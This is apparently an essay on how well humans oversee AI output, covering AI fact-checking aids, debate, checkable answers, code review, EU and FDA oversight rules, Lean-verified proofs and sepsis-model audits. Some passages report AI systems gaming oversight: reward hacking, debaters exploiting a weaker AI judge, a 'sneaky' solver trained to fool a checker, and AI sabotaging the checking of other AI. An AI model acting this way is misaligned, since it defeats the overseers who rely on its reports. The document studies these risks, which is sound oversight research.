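The AI fact-checker was more accurate than people, but people improved on its results by judging only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of those sentences, while the majority judgement of unaided people was right on 71.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. The reference answers came from careful human raters, so the study could not detect mistakes that those raters also made.

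Nobody checked the other 1,638 sentences. The AI was wrong about roughly 125 of them, which was more than half of all its errors and about three quarters of the errors that remained in the best arrangement. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Sending people only the doubtful cases uses their time efficiently, but it doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes.

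The researchers compared nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, and only one improved people's accuracy when the AI's verdict was right without reducing it when the verdict was wrong. This format showed people only the search results and selected quotations. When the AI's verdict was right, it raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

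When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence, their accuracy rose to 86% when the AI was right but fell below the unaided level when it was wrong. The written explanations in the skin-diagnosis experiment had the same effect. Quotations save people time finding evidence but let them draw their own conclusions. Showing people two opposing arguments from the AI neither helped nor harmed them, perhaps because they ignored both.

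The best kind of help also changed as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Showing raters only the evidence no longer measurably improved their judgements of the doubtful sentences, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made those judgements worse. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, an organization that tests its tools only on beginners could hinder its experienced overseers.

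### Judging debates between models

Debate has produced better results than advice from a single AI in two recent studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In debates about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. After talking to a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others,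 they chose the true statement 48.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% before.

Carro and colleagues see this as support for using debate in human oversight, but that seems optimistic. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the debates, too few to show that 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started well below 50%, so some of the rise could have occurred on a second attempt even without a debate. The difference between the final scores of the debate and single-adviser groups could also be due to chance.

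The study also tested AI judges. When not given false beliefs to start with, the commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. The human judges had a harder start, because the researchers had balanced each group so that about half held a false belief about the topic. Still, a human judge who is right 58% of the time adds little to a model that is right 85% of the time, unless the person errs on different questions and can tell when to disagree.

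Combining several people's judgements worked better. When the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question afterwards didn't improve accuracy further. Individuals who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right three quarters of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements. Asking several people therefore seems worthwhile, though it can't correct a misconception that most of them share.

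The effects of training models through debate are less clear. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this training reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it instead of doing the task. In another study they cite, training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes tests of several oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method worked less well as the system being overseen grew stronger.

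### Training models to write answers people can check

Developers can also try to make the answers easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could verify. They rewarded a "helpful" solver for correct solutions that the weak model accepted, and a "sneaky" solver for wrong solutions that it accepted. They then trained the weak model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the cycle.

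As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solver's work, even though the training had used only an AI checker. They became worse at judging the sneaky solver's work, so the training also produced more convincing mistakes. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. The helpful solver's solutions were easier to check than that model's but less accurate.

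Whether it is worth using a less accurate model with clearer reasoning depends on how many more errors people catch. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and people catch 20% of its errors, so 4% of the final answers are wrong. Another model is right 92% of the time, but people catch 60% of its errors because its reasoning is clear, so 3.2% of the final answers are wrong. The less accurate model is then safer, provided people don't wrongly override it more often. If people caught only 40% of its errors, 4.8% of the final answers would be wrong and the more accurate model would be better.

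*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers when a person who sometimes makes mistakes can reliably verify a model's answer by questioning it, without seeing how it reasoned. The argument requires a limit on those mistakes that holds after every possible conversation, because the model's replies can influence what the person asks next. The clinical experiments suggest this is hard to guarantee, since readers' error rates changed with what the software showed them.

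School mathematics is also a favourable case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that supervising each step of a model's reasoning has worked well in mathematics, where someone can often check the answer to a step. Open-ended work by AI agents often doesn't break down into such steps.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

Even when an AI's work can be checked, a skilled overseer needs time to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the company's code. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number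 of people reviewing them had risen only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written human comment still grew by about two thirds. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures describe how reviewers divided their attention but don't measure how many errors they caught.

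The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps human review had been catching little that tests and automated review would have missed. Or the errors may take longer to surface, since He and colleagues caution that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. Reviewers did scrutinize AI-authored work, which received about 9% more human comments than comparable work and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

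A similar change is happening in the software used to build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests each quarter. People wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, whether or not the code showed signs of AI use. They reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, typically by eight percentage points. But this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who submitted the code more than how they wrote it. Among heavy users that the study calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

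*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that developers may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded. One developer described going to the line that an AI comment pointed to and reaching their own conclusion. Such a comment is as easy to check as a mark on a mammogram, but it may also draw attention away from the lines without comments.

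### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some diagnostic software. The current text of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, detect malfunctions, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.

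The clinical evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. Physicians with AI training and radiologists who knew how accurate a program was still followed many of its wrong answers, though awareness may have helped somewhat. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty to promote this awareness is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on developers neglects causes that lie in design and working conditions. For example, the hospital, not the developer, decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour.

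Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name, it does require at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control. If each person catches 40% of false matches and they err independently, together they catch 64%. The second check adds nothing if the same resemblance fools both people.

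These duties do not yet apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

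The rules for medical devices could change again before then. MedTech Europe, an industry body, reports that the July amendments left devices subject to both the AI Act and the EU's separate medical device laws. But according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission has proposed revising the device laws so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

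### How the FDA tests for independent review

American regulators consider whether humans can review software's recommendations when deciding whether to regulate it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains four conditions that exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

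Another condition excludes any software that analyses medical images, so programs for mammography and colonoscopy remain regulated devices. The independent-review condition therefore matters mainly for software that works with records and text, where a thorough check can take as long as solving the case. If the software meets all four conditions, the doctor's review replaces some of the regulator's, so it matters more that the doctor's review works.

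The condition concerns what the software enables doctors to do, not how often they catch its errors. According to the training organization CITI Program, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data behind the software, how they validated it and its known limits. A doctor could read all of this and still be unable to tell whether a particular recommendation is right.

The FDA will consider how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it, according to the National Law Review. CITI Program reports that software for urgent, critical decisions generally fails the test because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also reports that the FDA warns of automation bias, especially in urgent settings. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made the errors that the program caused larger but not more frequent.

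In slides on the guidance, the FDA also says it may choose not to enforce its device rules (enforcement discretion) for software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. In the experiment with GPT-4's advice, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it named only one, though one might expect doctors to question a lone recommendation less.

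### Whether oversight rules can make flawed systems look safe

A rule requiring human oversight could do harm if it reassured people about a system that nobody can effectively oversee. Ben Green made this case about governments' use of algorithms, surveying 41 policies that require human oversight (abstract of the published version in *Algorithmics*, 2022). Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate, while letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

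The clinical evidence supports a milder version of the first claim. In most of the experiments on catching errors, reviewers caught between about a sixth and two thirds of the errors, which is too few for safety to depend on. The second claim can hold even if reviewers catch some errors. If officials approve a system because they assume that reviewers will catch nearly all its errors, the approval is a mistake even if reviewers catch 40% of them.

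Green (2021) proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For a system that recommends decisions, this evidence would include how often reviewers catch the system's mistakes and how often they wrongly override it, measured under a normal workload. The agency would need to keep repeating the test, because reviewers in the fact-checking study responded differently to the same help once they had practice, and because developers update their systems.

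Keeping a responsible person makes sense even where people catch few errors. Jain and colleagues argue that AI systems will still need people to say what they value, especially in new situations. They also warn that a capable AI could sabotage the checking of other AI systems, so developers shouldn't fully trust AI checkers unless people can supervise them. People may also be harder to fool with tricks designed to exploit an AI's weaknesses. Someone harmed by a decision also needs a person who can reconsider it and answer for it.

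None of these reasons requires one person to inspect every output. But the law often gives one person both the authority to stop a system and the task of noticing its individual mistakes, which that person may be poorly placed to do. Gitau points out that the law has not settled whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when a clinician accepts a wrong recommendation from an overconfident program. If the law holds the clinician responsible, the developer and the hospital have less reason to fix the program, even though only they may have the data to see that it is failing. Anyone held responsible for a system would need at least those data and the power to suspend it.

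## Checking an answer without following how it was reached

An overseer can sometimes check an AI system's answer without knowing how the system reached it. If a system factors 2,491 into 47 and 53, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether the system found them by a clever method or a lucky guess. Other answers take years to check, and for some, nobody agrees on what would count as a check.

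| Answer | What settles whether it is right | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample in mathematics | A calculation | Minutes |
| A proof written as computer code | A program that checks each step | Minutes to days |
| A mark on a mammogram | A biopsy | Days to weeks |
| A mammogram with no marks | Whether a cancer appears by the next screening | One to three years |
| A treatment plan | A comparison of many patients' outcomes | Often years |
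| A proposal for what to research next | No agreed test | Unknown |

Both mammogram rows come from the same software. Doctors don't biopsy women whose exams look normal, so a hospital learns about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The clearest case from 2026 is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point (*x*, *y*, *z*) into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

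In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that came out of work with the AI model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The three coordinates of the new point are:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

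The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). The last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the other coordinates takes a little more arithmetic, and checking the determinant takes some routine algebra.

Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", though the example itself looks to him like "a massive miracle" because roughly 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), dated the day of the announcement, confirms the counterexample with a proof-checking program called Isabelle. Others published checks in Lean, another such program, the same day.

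Nobody had to trust Fable or follow its search, because a wrong candidate would have failed the same arithmetic. Overseers can catch close to 100% of wrong answers of this kind, and checking the example takes far less skill than finding it. But few questions have answers that can be checked this way. If the conjecture had been true, no number of examples would have established it, and mathematicians would have needed a proof.

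### Proofs that a program can check

A proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can ruin it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result. Lean was designed to ease this bottleneck. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether or not a human mathematician would have thought of the step.

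On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

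OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Buzzard notes that none of the three had Lean code. If the faulty argument had been written in Lean, the kernel would normally have rejected a step because of the wrong sign.

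OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up. Three withdrawals in a day don't indicate the error rate, because nobody could have closely read the roughly 400 papers without code by then.

Formal checking has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results. Very large proofs still need powerful computers. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean. He would not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, which he managed on a 96-core machine that Anthropic let him use.

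The checker can also be wrong. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could make it accept a false proof. That is a good reason to check important results with two unrelated programs, as people did with the Jacobian counterexample.

### Whether the formal statement means what it should

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the theorem they care about. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem.

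The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a more dangerous example. The intended claim is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the formal version covers only primes equal to 4. No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. Lean therefore offers some protection against a formal statement that is stronger than intended, but none against one that is weaker.

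OpenAI's release has a similar problem. Buzzard reports that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is an intermediate result. A reader who took the presence of code as a guarantee would be trusting an unchecked proof.

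People who know Lean can usually read a statement easily, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense up to a point, since leaving a real group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But an extra entry might go unnoticed.

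A mistaken shared definition could affect every later theorem that uses it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated formalization effort but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research that AI has translated into Lean, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that theorem-proving benchmarks supply the formal statement, so a good score does not show that a model can write the right one.

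*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten earlier results that OpenAI announced in August. According to the project's records, the Lean proofs of the main results had no gaps. The audit still treats the connection between the readable papers and the code as essential to assessing the results.

Asking another AI to look for mistakes is easier than writing a formal proof, but gives weaker assurance. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that took about three days to find with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and another day to repair. Several AI agents searched for counterexamples to its intermediate claims, and a collaborator had Claude Opus 5 audit the proof twice. The author treated agreement among the models only as evidence for further checking. That seems wise, because Goel's team found that different models make similar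 mistakes.

### Whether anyone understands the result

People can be certain that a result is true without knowing why. The day after the Jacobian counterexample was announced, Tao published an explanation based on factoring. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear and a quadratic factor. Multiplying any of these pairs gives the same cubic, which is why the counterexample sends three points to one place. Tao confirmed one remaining step by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain why the formula contains the terms it does, but not why they have those particular coefficients.

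These gaps do not make the counterexample less certain. Understanding matters more when no quick calculation can check the result. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the new method takes about *n*^1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps even with no overhead, so nobody could confirm the improvement by timing a program.

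An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening an argument is hard without seeing why it works, so their version is good evidence that they understood the model's proof. Another paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), also simplifies the argument, which gives later readers less to check.

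Experts cannot give every AI-written paper this much attention. Xie (2026, *What the Machine Invented*) searched OpenAI's manuscripts on 38 of the 372 problems for reusable ideas but left checking their validity to later study. Xie also describes applying one of the ideas to another problem. If researchers build on results faster than anyone checks them, a mistake can spread, as the sign error did to two other manuscripts.

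### Auditing outcomes across many patients

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, but a hospital can test a system without following its reasoning by comparing its predictions with what happened to many patients. A well-known example concerns the Epic sepsis model, commercial software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital:

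| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software gave a warning in only 33% of sepsis cases. The absence of a warning was very weak evidence against sepsis, since 5.4% of patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

A doctor could not have discovered this from individual alerts. About five of every 100 patients without an alert would have sepsis, compared with six or seven if the alerts had been random. Doctors might have noticed that about seven out of eight alerts were false alarms, but that would not have told them how many cases the software missed. The researchers could measure both the false alarms and the missed cases without knowing how the software calculated its scores. Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing X-ray models by race for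 a similar reason.

The audit measured the software's errors, but not how many of them clinicians caught. Doctors or nurses may have recognized the sepsis and treated it promptly in many of the patients without an alert.

### Where outcome checks fall short

An audit can come too late for the patients whose outcomes reveal the problem. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, and a faulty software update raises the number of cancers that surface between screenings from 1.5 to 2 per 1,000. Among the women screened in the first year, 200 such cancers would appear instead of 150, far more than chance would explain. But if the programme waited two years for complete results, it would screen another 200,000 women with the same software, which would miss about 100 cancers among them that the old version would have caught.

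A smaller programme might not notice the increase. With 10,000 women a year, it would expect 15 of these cancers before the update and 20 after it. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one year in eight, so its managers would have little reason to blame the software.

The recorded outcome can also be misleading. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, an audit may count a useful warning as a false alarm. Conversely, treatment can make a worthless prediction look accurate, as in the experiment with an invented disease. The MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the AI, but such trials take longer and cost more than examining existing records.

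Some work has no agreed measure of success. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, describes this difficulty in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, a comparable test would need tasks that take a skilled person about seven working weeks. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the quality of a model's work is much harder to establish without a checkable answer.

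A system's record on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of its work. A developer can time a program that an AI has rewritten to run faster, but may not know for years whether the AI chose a worthwhile problem to work on. Outcome audits also depend on having many similar cases. If an AI proposes something that an organization will do only once and cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of its records, people have to judge the plan before carrying it out.
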